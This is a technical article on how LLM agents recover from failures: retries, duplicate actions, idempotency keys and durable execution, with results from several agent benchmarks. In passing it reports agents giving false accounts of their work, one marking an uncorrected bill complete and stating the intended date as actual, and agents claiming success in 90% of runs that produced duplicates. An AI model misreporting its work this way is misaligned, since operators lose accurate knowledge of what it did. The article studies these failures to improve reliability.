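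A restart is nevertheless the better choice if the mistake came early. In one SaaS-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting application. At step 259 it instead created an individual customer under the name of the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, then attached invoices and a payment to that record. The agent lost only 1 of 33 points for the wrong customer type itself, but it lost 9 more on later checks that depended on the record. A balance report displayed both names next to the expected amount, which the agent took as confirmation. Retrying any call after step 259 would have left the wrong record in place. Correcting it would have required the agent to notice and repair the error, or the operator to return both the agent and the application to an earlier state.

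### What a new draw can see of the old plan

A model retains nothing from a failed call except what the program puts into the next context, so whether a retry continues the old plan depends largely on where the plan was written.

| Where the plan for the lamp was | Does a retry of the third call see it? |
|---|---|
| A visible message or to-do list in the context | Yes |
| Reasoning from an earlier call that the program sends back | Usually, if the same model handles the retry |
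| Reasoning from an earlier call that the program left out | No |
| Only in the output of the failed call | No |

If the context contains the line "Remedy: replacement; remaining step: tell the customer", the model is much less likely to continue with a refund. A refund is still possible because the model samples its output, but the line restores information that tool results alone don't contain.

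A written plan can also preserve a mistake. In the expense-claim task, Claude Opus 4.6 found at step 124 that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it. By step 165 its to-do file listed the bill as complete, although the date had not changed, and its final summary gave the intended date as the actual one. A retry after step 165 would have started with the bill already marked complete. A plan is safer to retry from if the program records completed steps from tool results, such as the number of the new lamp order, and the model writes only the remaining steps.

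Reasoning is harder to preserve because providers hide most of it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's service returns the full reasoning only in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the program must send back unchanged with the results of any tool calls. Recent Claude models keep the blocks from all earlier turns, but older ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, discard them when a new user message arrives. A program should therefore report a failed tool call to one of these older models as a tool result, because sending the error as a user message would make the model lose the reasoning behind the steps it has already taken.

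Switching to another model after a failure can have the same effect. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning that either of them produced. If a program using Fable 5.2 falls back to Claude Opus 5.5, the service drops the earlier reasoning without an error, and Opus 5.5 receives the label and the lamp order but not the decision behind them. On Anthropic's own service, switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning. A developer who needs the fallback to work in both directions can keep the plan in visible text.

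Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that makes Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if earlier messages, instructions or tools have been changed. Developers can choose to have the service drop the affected thinking blocks instead. The rule applies to every account using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models, including Opus 5.5. Anthropic introduced it because people were editing conversations to extract Claude's reasoning and train other models on it, but it also affects ordinary recovery code, such as a program that summarises old messages to save space before it retries.

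OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, guidance written for GPT-5.5, recommends that programs send back all reasoning, tool calls and tool results since the last user message. If OpenAI is storing the conversation, a program can do this by referring to the previous response. Otherwise, it has to request an encrypted copy of the reasoning and return it. For Gemini 3 models, Google's *Thought signatures* states that a request fails if it omits the encrypted reasoning attached to a function call. That error alerts the developer, whereas failing to follow OpenAI's recommendation may only make the agent less consistent.

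These rules preserve reasoning from completed calls, but the reasoning in an interrupted call is usually lost. Anthropic sends the encrypted copy at the end of each block, so if the connection breaks partway through a block, the program has nothing to send back. Claude models since version 4.6 also reject requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply, so the program can't request the rest of a partial answer that way. An output that stops at its token limit is easier to handle because the response arrives intact. The program can send it back unchanged with a new message, and the model can continue from there.

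With OpenAI's reasoning models, a response can reach its token limit before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. Retrying with the same limit may well fail the same way. OpenAI suggests at first reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

### Whether to include the error

After a rejected output, the program can resend the original context, which is a blind retry, or add the rejected output and an error message to it. The better choice depends first on how often fresh draws contain the fault. In the earlier example, 30% of draws lacked the order number, so at least one of two blind retries succeeds 91% of the time. If the order system instead accepts dates only in an unusual, undocumented format, and 95% of draws use a different one, at least one of ten blind retries succeeds only 40% of the time. An error message that names the format gives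 the model the missing information, so a single retry will probably be enough.

The argument against including the error is that models tend to continue the patterns in their context, and a record of mistakes is one such pattern. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn.

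Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Larger models handled long histories better, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, whereas removing the earlier history reduced it. They also report the effect in three more realistic agent benchmarks.

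Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later paper on similar tasks, summarises the result in the same way. Since current frontier models also reason before they answer, old errors may do less harm than the results for non-thinking models suggest. But the thinking models in the experiment did not refer back to their earlier answers, and they could work out the total again from the information in the context. An agent that has ordered a lamp can't ignore its earlier steps in this way, because the order still exists.

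The experiment is only indirect evidence about retries because it presented wrong totals to the model as normal answers. A retry message identifies the output as wrong and may explain why, which could discourage the model from repeating the error. A direct test would compare blind and informed retries from the same failed step, both for faults that are common in fresh draws and for rare ones.

The amount of added text may also matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text into the context disrupted a counter the model updated at every step far more than it disrupted the processing within each step. If this carries over to agents, a long error log could make a model lose its place in a plan even if it can still carry out each step correctly.

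A program can often avoid these risks by keeping only the useful information from a failed attempt. For the unusual date format, it can return to the context from before the failure and add one line stating the format. The model can then resample without the rejected output or a page of error text in its context. This works only if the attempt changed nothing outside the conversation. If a tool has already acted, the record of that action has to stay in the context.

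The program should remove the failed attempt before it makes the next call. On Claude models that check earlier messages, deleting the attempt then leaves the context of all the remaining reasoning unchanged. If the agent has already taken further steps, deleting it changes the context of the newer reasoning, and the service will reject the request or drop that reasoning, along with any plan it contains.

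## When a regenerated action happens twice

A retry can also do harm when the agent's plan stays the same. If an agent has carried out an action but has no record of it, it may repeat the action. An idempotency key prevents this only if the repeated request has the same key, and a model that generates the request again may write a different one.

### A payment under two reference numbers

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment that goes wrong in this way. A user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The agent's software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state that it can restore after a failure. The model then writes a transfer request with a new reference number, and the bank sends the money. Next, the agent calls another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes. The software restores the checkpoint, so the model's context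 contains the user's request but no record of the transfer. The model requests the transfer again with a different reference number, and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

The bank's software checks for duplicates only by reference number. Restoring the agent did not change the bank's records, which now show two valid transfers. Neither looks wrong, since a customer may well pay the same person the same amount twice.

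Zheng and colleagues tested this by running the coding agent Claude Code, with the open model Qwen3-32B, against a simulated bank that checked reference numbers. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. With only ten runs, the result is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The experiment also used only one model and simulated services, so it can't establish how common the problem is in practice.

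The comparison shows that restoring the agent led to the second transfer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference number. Isolating that effect would require restored runs in which the program supplied the original number. The bank's duplicate check should have caught the second transfer in those runs, so the new number very probably let the second payment through.

Zheng and colleagues also collected problem reports from 12 agent frameworks and tools. Users described repeated charges in n8n, resent emails in CrewAI, and tools that ran again when LangGraph resumed a task. In some of these reports, the software ran a step twice, which can duplicate an action even if the model never rewrites the request.

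### Replay or fork

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. The model is supposed to ignore details that normally change between attempts, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that reflect what the user wanted, such as the amount and the recipient.

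If the two calls mean the same thing, ACRFence "replays" the logged response without contacting the bank, so the agent in the example would receive the confirmation of the first transfer. If the calls differ, perhaps because the recipient is now Carol, ACRFence blocks the new call and shows the agent the old one. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch, or "fork". Forking is useful because people sometimes restore an agent to try something different. It doesn't reverse the earlier action, though, so Bob would keep his 500 dollars after the agent paid Carol.

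Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the failure but did not implement ACRFence, so we don't yet know how accurate the comparison would be. If the user owed Bob two payments of 500 dollars, the comparing model might mistake the second for a repeat and return the old receipt, and Bob would get only one payment. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that a tool's name and the text of a call aren't enough to distinguish a repeat from a new action, so the agent's software must record which action each call refers to.

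### Duplicates after a timeout

An agent that hasn't crashed usually remembers sending a request, but after a timeout it may not know whether the request took effect. For *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (September 2026), Li built LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services for tasks such as billing customers, sending email and deploying software. LIMBO introduces faults into tool calls and records every action that takes effect. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies, using a simple agent loop and three common agent programs.

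The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate action in the main experiment, where agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. It leaves out the ninth model, GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of the planned episodes.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action takes effect, but the reply is lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action takes effect, but the server reports an error | 8% | 47% |
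| The request times out, then takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivers one request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well after a lost reply because they usually checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. This check often failed when the original request was still on its way. Suppose a request to send an email times out after 30 seconds, but the mail server sends it at 90 seconds. LIMBO's Sent folder can be two minutes behind, so the email may not appear until 210 seconds. An agent that waits two minutes after the timeout checks at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request created a duplicate.

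Being able to look up an action could even make duplication more likely. When an action had taken effect despite an error or timeout, frontier agents duplicated it in 13% of episodes if they had no way to look it up, and in 28–31% if they could look it up but could not safely repeat it. Without a lookup, agents usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened. A real operator might not have such complete information.

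Agents also rarely alerted anyone to the duplicates. In 90% of episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Why checking first has limits

Li proves that checking cannot, in general, solve the problem of delayed requests. After a timeout, the original request may have failed for good, or it may still take effect later. Until it does, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case must eventually resend the request, so if the delay is long enough, it will also resend in the second.

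More precisely, suppose the agent always finishes within a time T of the timeout if the original request has failed, and lookups lag behind reality by λ. If the original takes effect after a delay δ, and

δ > T + λ

the agent will certainly create a duplicate. For an agent that finishes within five minutes and uses a lookup with a two-minute lag, any delay of more than seven minutes is enough. The proof assumes that repeating the action has a further effect and that the service doesn't accept idempotency keys. An agent can avoid the duplicate by giving up or asking for help, but then it no longer finishes the job by itself in every case where the original has failed.

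If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait for that delay plus the lookup's lag, check once, and then safely decide whether to repeat the action. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds plus any lag achieved exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. Exactly-once success means that the task succeeded and no required action happened more times than it should have. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting for an hour raised exactly-once success only to 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

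Checking is still much better than retrying blindly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a program that checks the outside service's state before allowing a retry. The tests used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault rate, the program reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison somewhat overstates the program's benefit, because the ordinary agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

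In a separate test on one of the tasks, Mansoor and colleagues compared an agent that checked and then retried with one that only checked. The agent that only checked produced duplicates in fewer runs (20%, compared with 28%) and completed the task more often (80%, compared with 72%). The experiment was small, but it suggests that retrying can do more harm than good even after a check.

Telling a model that its retries will be checked can also make it less careful. Li tested a protective program that told the model it would verify an action before allowing an identical retry. With GPT-6 Sol, requests for human help after a delayed request fell from 12% of episodes to 3%, while duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The program's lookup was no better than the model's own at detecting a request in transit.

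### Reusing the original key

Idempotency keys avoid this problem because the agent doesn't need to know what happened to the first request. In Li's second proof, the agent resends the request with the same key until it receives a reply. The reply shows that the action has happened at least once, and the key ensures that it hasn't happened twice, even if the first request arrives late.

Most of LIMBO's tools did not accept keys in the main experiment. When Li changed them to accept a key for every action that needed one, agents supplied keys in 98% of episodes without any other help. Duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models, and those from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%.

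The remaining duplicates occurred when agents didn't use the keys consistently. Li examined the cases in which an agent resent a delayed request.

| Key on the repeated request | Repeats | Share that caused a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same key as the first request | 432 | 0% |
| First request had no key | 56 | 68% |
| New key invented for the repeat | 2 | 100% |

In the last row, one agent's new key was the old one with "-retry1" added. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but we would expect this result because the service is designed to treat requests with different keys as different actions.

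LIMBO's agents invented a new key in only 2 of the 434 repeats whose first request had one, whereas the restored agent in Zheng and colleagues' experiment duplicated the payment every time. The likely reason is that LIMBO's agents could still see the first request, including its key, in their context, while the restored agent had lost that record. The experiments also used different models, so they don't establish how much the missing record mattered, but preserving the key is clearly safer than relying on the model to reproduce it.

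Even when the key is in the context, a model may not reuse it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) asked models what to do after a software tool timed out. The prompt included the original key and stated that only this key could make a retry safe. Some versions also listed a second, useless key, and its description had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Description of the extra key | Decisions that reused the original key |
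|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 of 40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 |

With the description "Candidate recovery key", the model retried with the useless key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. With the description "Unrelated", it never used the wrong key but still left the problem unresolved 18 times. A benchmark that counted only duplicates would miss these unresolved problems.

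Liu and colleagues then evaluated each decision in three situations that would look identical to the model: the first attempt had failed permanently, was still running, or had succeeded but did not yet appear in the lookup. Retrying with the useless key caused a duplicate in the last two situations and succeeded in the first only by luck.

The pattern held with other wordings. When the prompt called the extra key a possible, potential or proposed recovery key, Luna reused the original key in 27 of 120 decisions, compared with 113 of 120 when the description was neutral. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, reused the original key every time in the first set of prompts. The experiment covered only four invented tasks and ran with the models' reasoning turned off, so Luna may do better in normal use. A program can remove the risk by attaching the original key itself and ignoring any key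 the model supplies.

### One reworded email and three kinds of key

The program still needs a way to produce the same key after a crash. In the earlier example of the broken lamp, suppose the support agent emails the customer a return label and the program crashes before it records sending the email. The first email says, "Your return label is attached. We're sorry about the lamp." After the restart, the model writes, "Here is the label for returning your lamp." If the mail service accepts idempotency keys, whether it sends the second email depends on where the key comes from. The keys below are invented examples.

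| Source of the key | Key for the first email | Key for the reworded email | Emails the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | label-7f3a | label-c91e | Two |
| The program hashes the whole request | 5b21 | e80c | Two |
| The program assigns it to the step | case-481/return-label | case-481/return-label | One |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, but changing a single word almost always gives a different one. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* advises agent developers to hash the workflow's ID, the type of task and the body of the request, so that a repeat produces the same key. This works if the program resends the original body. If the model writes the email again, the body changes and so does the key.

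Mansoor and colleagues' key has the same weakness. It also includes the time, rounded to a fixed interval. With ten-minute intervals, requests at 10:09 and 10:11 would get different keys even if their text was identical.

A program can instead hash only the fields of the request that should stay the same. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system in which each tool's developer chooses these fields. If the fields are the customer, the order and the type of email, the reworded message gets the same key as the original. But if two lamps in the same order arrived broken and the customer needs two labels, both emails get the same key and the second is never sent.

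A key assigned to the step doesn't depend on the model's wording. Before sending the email, the program has to save either the key or the information needed to recompute it. Naming the step by its purpose is safer than numbering it. If the model emails the label and then orders the new lamp, but does these in the opposite sequence after a restart, the label changes from step 1 to step 2 and gets a new key. The name "return-label" still matches, provided the program can tell which call is for the label. A separate tool for sending return labels would make this easy, but with a general email tool, the program would have to work out what each message is for.

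A service may return an error for a regenerated request even if its key matches the original's. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a proposed web standard that was still a draft in October 2026, forbids reusing a key with different content. A service that follows the draft should answer the reworded email with error 422, or with error 409 if it is still processing the first one. The draft also lets a service compare only selected parts of a request, so the service could accept the reworded email as a repeat and return a response consistent with the first. Stripe's payment service compares a request's parameters with those of the original and returns an error if they differ.

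The 422 error prevents a second email, but it doesn't prove that the first one reached the customer. The program should handle this error itself, because a model that receives "key already used" might try a new key and send the duplicate. If the program stored the first email's text and key, it can resend both unchanged and avoid the error.

Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request that reuses it as new. An agent that crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday could therefore charge a customer twice even with the correct key. After a long interruption, the program needs to look for the original charge before it resends anything.

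### Which duplicates come from the new draw

To tell whether a new draw caused a duplicate, a developer can consider what would have happened if the program had resent the original request unchanged.

| Situation | Original request resent unchanged | Request generated again by the model |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is lost, and the service accepts no keys | Duplicate | Duplicate, unless the model checks first |
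| The reply is lost, and the first request had a key | No duplicate | Duplicate if the key changes |
| The network delivers an unkeyed request twice | Duplicate without any resend | The model isn't involved |

By this test, many duplicates have nothing to do with language models. Li ran four models with software that resent tool calls up to three times after a timeout, server error or rate limit, without telling the model. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The software sent the same request each time, so resampling did not cause these duplicates. The automatic retries in OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries only repeat requests for text, but the same policy in a client for a payment or mail service can repeat an action.

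In Li's experiment, letting the model choose the next step was safer than automatically resending the original request. Automatic retries reduced GPT-6 Sol's success rate from 79% to 51%, while the weakest model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, fell only from 59% to 48%. GPT-6 Sol lost more because it would usually have checked before trying again.

The second payment to Bob is different, because the bank could have recognised an unchanged request by its reference number. An ordinary program could make the same mistake by generating a random reference number after each restart, and AWS warns developers against doing this. A language model may also change the rest of the request, in which case the usual advice to hash the request fails because the hash changes too. If the model writes the reference number itself, fully repeatable inference would also prevent the second payment.

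Repeatable inference would probably make less difference to the timeouts in LIMBO. When Li ran the same situation twice, the agent's first action after the timeout matched in 82% of 272 pairs. Yet in a different set of 868 repeated episodes, the two runs matched 96% of the time on whether a duplicate occurred. One agent may look up a missing post immediately while another finishes a different task first, and both can still avoid posting twice. That set includes faults whose outcome hardly depends on the agent, but the results still suggest that the type of fault and the design of the tool usually mattered more than which action the model sampled first.

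## Recording model outputs and replaying them

With durable execution, a program that restarts after a crash reads the saved model output instead of calling the model again, which avoids a new draw. Temporal (2025), whose durable execution software runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gives the example of an agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before it finds a hotel. If the agent starts over without a record, it may book flights to Japan, and someone has to cancel the first booking. A record lets it keep looking for hotels in Whistler.

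### How the program restarts

The core of a durable agent fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
function step(id, operation, input):
    if record contains id:
        return record[id]
    result = operation(input)
    record[id] = result          # saved to a database
    return result

history = [customer's request]
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    action = step("model-" + n, call_model, history)
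    if action is "finish": stop
    result = step("tool-" + n, run_tool, action)
    add action and result to history
```

In the example of the broken lamp, the agent emailed a return label and ordered a new lamp before its third model call failed. Suppose the program crashes during that call. When it restarts, it runs the loop from the top with the customer's original request. The record contains "model-1", so the program reads the model's earlier choice to email the label from the record instead of calling the model again. The record also contains "tool-1", so the customer doesn't get a second email. The program replays the lamp order in the same way, then finds no entry for "model-3" and calls the model. If the program saved the complete outputs, including any reasoning, the model's context is the same as before the crash.

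In Temporal's software, the loop is a "Workflow", the operations that reach the outside world are "Activities", and a process called a Worker runs the code. A separate service stores the results in Event History. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains that when a Worker dies, the service waits for a timeout, 10 seconds by default, and schedules the work again. A Worker then fetches the history and runs the Workflow from the beginning. It supplies the recorded result for each Activity that has already finished, and runs Activities normally once it reaches the end of the history.

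This works only if the code between the steps follows the same path each time. The walkthrough includes a faulty Workflow that picks a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. The number is 84 in the first run, so the history contains a timer. During the replay it is 14, so the code skips the timer and requests the next Activity. That request doesn't match the history, so the replay can't continue.

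A model call inside the Workflow could cause the same mismatch, so Temporal tells developers to put model calls in Activities. The agent can still take a different path for every customer, because the Workflow only has to respond the same way to the same sequence of model outputs.

### A crash between the answer and the record

An Activity's result enters the history only when the Activity returns. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a Worker that completes an Activity but crashes just before it notifies the service. The history doesn't show that the Activity finished, so Temporal runs it again. Temporal guarantees that the program will receive each Activity's completion exactly once, but the Activity may run several times, and if it calls a model, each run samples a new output.

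Mistral AI's *Activities*, the documentation for a similar system, says that a model may return a different completion on a retry. It treats the retry as safe because each successful attempt records one completion. As with the lost call in the lamp case, this is reasonable only if nothing has used the lost output. A tool may already have acted on it, or a user may have read it as it streamed.

The pseudocode therefore saves the model's choice before running the tool. Suppose the model chooses to refund the customer $80, and the program crashes at one of three points.

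| When the program crashes | Model call and tool call are separate steps | Both calls are one step |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saves the model's answer | New draw, but no tool has acted | New draw, but no tool has acted |
| Just before it requests the refund | It requests the recorded refund | New draw, but no tool has acted |
| Just after the refund goes through | It requests the same refund again | New draw, which may order a lamp as well |

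A second refund is still possible in the last row even with separate steps, because the tool call has its own save gap. But the repeated request has the same amount and recipient as the first, so the payment service may recognise it. Temporal suggests combining the run's ID with the Activity's ID to make an idempotency key, since both stay the same on every attempt. This key avoids the problem of the new reference number that caused duplicate payments after a restored checkpoint. The key doesn't help if someone restarts the whole task as a new run, because the new run has a different ID.

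### How much of the work runs again

Some systems save progress less often. LangGraph, a library for building agents, represents an agent as a graph of functions called nodes and saves a checkpoint as the program moves between them. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a restarted program resumes at the beginning of the node where it stopped, not at the exact line. If the developer used LangGraph's other programming interface, the program resumes at the beginning of the entry function.

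Suppose one node asks the model for a remedy, carries it out, then asks the model to write to the customer. If the program crashes while the model is writing, LangGraph reruns all three operations. The first model call might now return a refund as the remedy, although the lamp is already on order. LangChain's solution is to wrap each operation in a "task", which saves its result inside the node. After a restart, the program reads the results of finished tasks and reruns only the unfinished one.

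The timing of the save also matters. LangGraph has three durability modes:

- "exit" saves only when the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses for a person, so a process crash loses all the steps in between.
- "async" saves each step while the next one runs.
- "sync" finishes saving before the next step starts.

If the process crashes in LangChain's "async" mode while a tool call is carrying out the model's choice, the action may go through with no record of that choice. For example, an agent could issue a refund without the decision to issue it being saved. LangChain describes the risk in this mode as small, but an agent that spends money or sends messages should use "sync", even though it is slower.

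Smaller steps mean less repeated work but more records. According to Temporal, splitting an Activity into three adds entries to the history, which has a limited size. Developers can also combine the two systems through Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which runs each LangGraph node or task as an Activity or as part of the Workflow. A node that runs as a single Activity still repeats as a whole, so developers have to choose step boundaries carefully in either system.

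Temporal and LangChain use the word "replay" for different operations. A replay in Temporal reads old results and doesn't call the model for completed steps. LangChain warns that a replay in LangGraph's "time travel" feature reruns the nodes after a chosen checkpoint, including their model calls, and may return different results. A developer who expects LangGraph to behave like Temporal could send real emails while trying to inspect an old run.

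### Fetching the original response from the provider

Durable execution can't restore an answer that never reached the program, but the provider may still have it. In OpenAI's background mode, the first request returns a response ID while the model continues working on the server, and the client can use this ID to fetch the result later. Google's *Background execution* describes a similar feature for Gemini models. xAI's *Responses* also supports retrieval by ID, but not background processing, so a client that loses the connection early may never learn the ID. xAI's *Deferred Chat Completions* describes a separate feature that returns an ID first and the answer later.

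| Service | What the client can recover | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, background mode | The finished response or the rest of its stream | About 10 minutes with storage off, longer with it on |
| Google, background execution | The finished response or the rest of its stream | 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier |
| xAI, Responses | The finished response | 30 days |
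| xAI, deferred completions | The finished response, once only | 24 hours |

To resume a stream, the client stores the number or ID of the last event it received and requests the events that follow. The text continues exactly where it left off because the model kept generating it while the client was disconnected. OpenAI allows this only if the original request enabled both background mode and streaming. In ordinary mode, closing the connection cancels the response, so a client that loses its connection may have nothing to fetch.

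Resuming a stream doesn't always work. In *This response can no longer be streamed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports an error message with a five-minute limit. *Streaming Resume broken on Interactions API* describes Gemini research runs that often failed to resume, even when the prompt was just "hi". These are individual reports and the companies may have fixed the problems since, but a client should be ready to fetch the finished response if it can't resume the stream.

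Anthropic's *Streaming messages* instead tells developers to save the partial text from a broken stream and send a new request asking the model to continue it. For Claude 4.6 and later models, developers put the partial text in a user message with an instruction to continue. The continuation is a new sample from a longer context, so it may differ from the ending the model was about to produce. Atlassian tried such an instruction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model sometimes continued the text and sometimes explained that the interrupted text had already fulfilled the request.

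Anthropic notes that a client can't recover part of a tool call in this way. If the support agent's connection breaks halfway through a refund request, the program has to call the model again, and the model may return a different action.

Retrieval by ID fits with durable execution. The program can use one step to start a background response and save its ID, and a second step to fetch the result. Temporal's *Activity Execution* lists polling later as one of the standard ways to collect a result from an outside system. If a response takes five minutes to generate and the program needs 0.2 seconds to get and save the ID, a crash at a random moment in those five minutes has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of losing the response. Without a saved ID, any crash in that time would lead to a new draw.

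If the program crashes before saving a response, the second step can usually fetch it again. xAI's deferred completions are an exception because the client can collect each response only once. If the program crashes after collecting a response but before saving it, the response is lost.

### What a record needs to contain

A program recovering from a crash mainly needs the results of completed steps, but a developer who wants to understand the run later needs more. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent run. Each record contains the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. Each call is identified by a name and a number, so the third call to a function named "agent" is agent[3].

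| Item | Example of a problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact context | Nobody can tell which version of the refund policy the model received |
| Complete output | The program can't send the model's earlier reasoning back to it |
| Model version | A change of model looks like ordinary variation between draws |
| Settings and available tools | A lower output limit looks like a fault in the model |
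| Tool results, including errors | The program has to look up an order that has since changed |
| Clock values | A refund that was valid on day 30 fails in a replay on day 31 |
| Random values | The code takes a different branch and no longer matches the record |

Temporal provides its own functions for reading the time and generating random numbers, which save the values in the history. If a program reads the computer's ordinary clock instead, the value isn't saved. A replay reads the model's output from the record, so the model doesn't have to generate it again. Generating the same output again would require repeatable inference, even with a complete record.

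It is easy to leave the model's context out of a recording. Temporal's *AI Engineering Patterns* recommends keeping prompt templates inside Activities, so that later changes to a template can't affect a replay. Temporal records what the Workflow passes to an Activity and what the Activity returns. If the Activity receives only a case number and builds the prompt itself, the finished prompt won't appear in the history, so the Activity has to return or store a copy.

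### Personal data and storage limits

A complete record of the support agent's work contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and perhaps passwords pasted into messages. Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets before writing to disk but keeps the structure that tests rely on. Redaction suits tests that developers will share, but a program recovering from a crash needs the customer's real address to send the lamp. Recovery records therefore need encryption, restricted access and a deletion date instead of redaction. Redaction can also change a test if the code depends on the missing value, such as a postcode used to choose a warehouse.

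Storing responses with the provider involves a similar trade-off. Google requires storage for background execution, so a customer who opts out can't fetch a lost response. OpenAI allows background mode without long-term storage, but the client then has only about 10 minutes to collect the result. Google lets clients delete a stored response, which a program could do as soon as it has saved its own copy.

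Agent records grow quickly because the program resends the conversation with every model call. If each step adds s kilobytes and the record stores the full context every time, n calls take up

s · n(n + 1) / 2

kilobytes. With 8 KB per step, this reaches 50 MB after about 112 calls, a typical length for the office tasks in SaaS-Bench. By default, Temporal terminates a run whose history exceeds 50 MB or 51,200 events. Storing only the new text from each step would take less than 1 MB for the same 112 calls, and the program could rebuild each context from the pieces.

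Single items can also be too large. Temporal's *External Storage* gives a default limit of 2 MB for each input or result, and describes how to keep larger items in a separate store with only a reference in the history. Without external storage, the service rejects an oversized result and the Activity fails, as Temporal's *Troubleshoot payload and gRPC message size limit errors* explains. A tool could then send an email but still fail because its log was too long to save. External storage avoids this, but a replay will fail if someone deletes a stored item that the history still refers to.

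### Testing a fix against a recorded failure

Developers can also use a record to test changes to an agent's code. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* shows how to load an old history and run the current Workflow code against it. The test raises an error if the code's requests no longer match the history, so developers can check whether a new version can take over runs already in progress. The test doesn't run the code inside the Activities.

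Chawla and Koul built Chronicle to test that code as well. In a full replay, every model call, tool call and routing decision returns its recorded output, and only the code between them runs. In a "cut-point" replay, the developer chooses some calls to run live with new code, while the rest return their recorded outputs.

In one of the six test incidents, an agent receives a request to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. The tool treats the figure as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The fix limits the value of a sale. A cut-point replay passes the model's recorded tool call to the new version of the tool, and the test checks that the tool blocks the sale. The other incidents include a refund calculated from an order number and the deletion of a production file.

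Chawla and Koul compared this with full stubbing, in which every call returns its recorded result. They also generated 192 "mutants", copies of the fixed tools with one small change each, such as replacing > with ≥. A test catches a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the correct fix.

| Code under test | Cut-point replay | Full stubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Original faulty tool | Fails 6 of 6, as it should | Fails 6 of 6, as it should |
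| Fixed tool | Passes 6 of 6 | Passes 0 of 6 |
| Fixed tool with a harmless edit | Passes 6 of 6 | Passes 0 of 6 |
| Mutants of the fixed tool | Catches 51 of 192 | Catches 0 of 192 |

Cut-point replay missed 141 mutants, but none of them let the unsafe action through. Of the 141, 110 did not change behavior on the recorded input, and the other 31 changed only details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. The tests caught 62% of the 82 mutants that did change behavior on that input. But each recording contains only one input, so a fix that blocks the recorded sale might still allow a different bad one.

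Full stubbing is a weak baseline because it never runs the tool, so it can't detect changes to it. An ordinary unit test that passed the recorded arguments to the tool would probably have caught the same 51 mutants. Cut-point replay should be more useful when a failure involves several components, but the six incidents don't test this because each has only three steps (a model call, a tool call and another model call), with no loops or retries.

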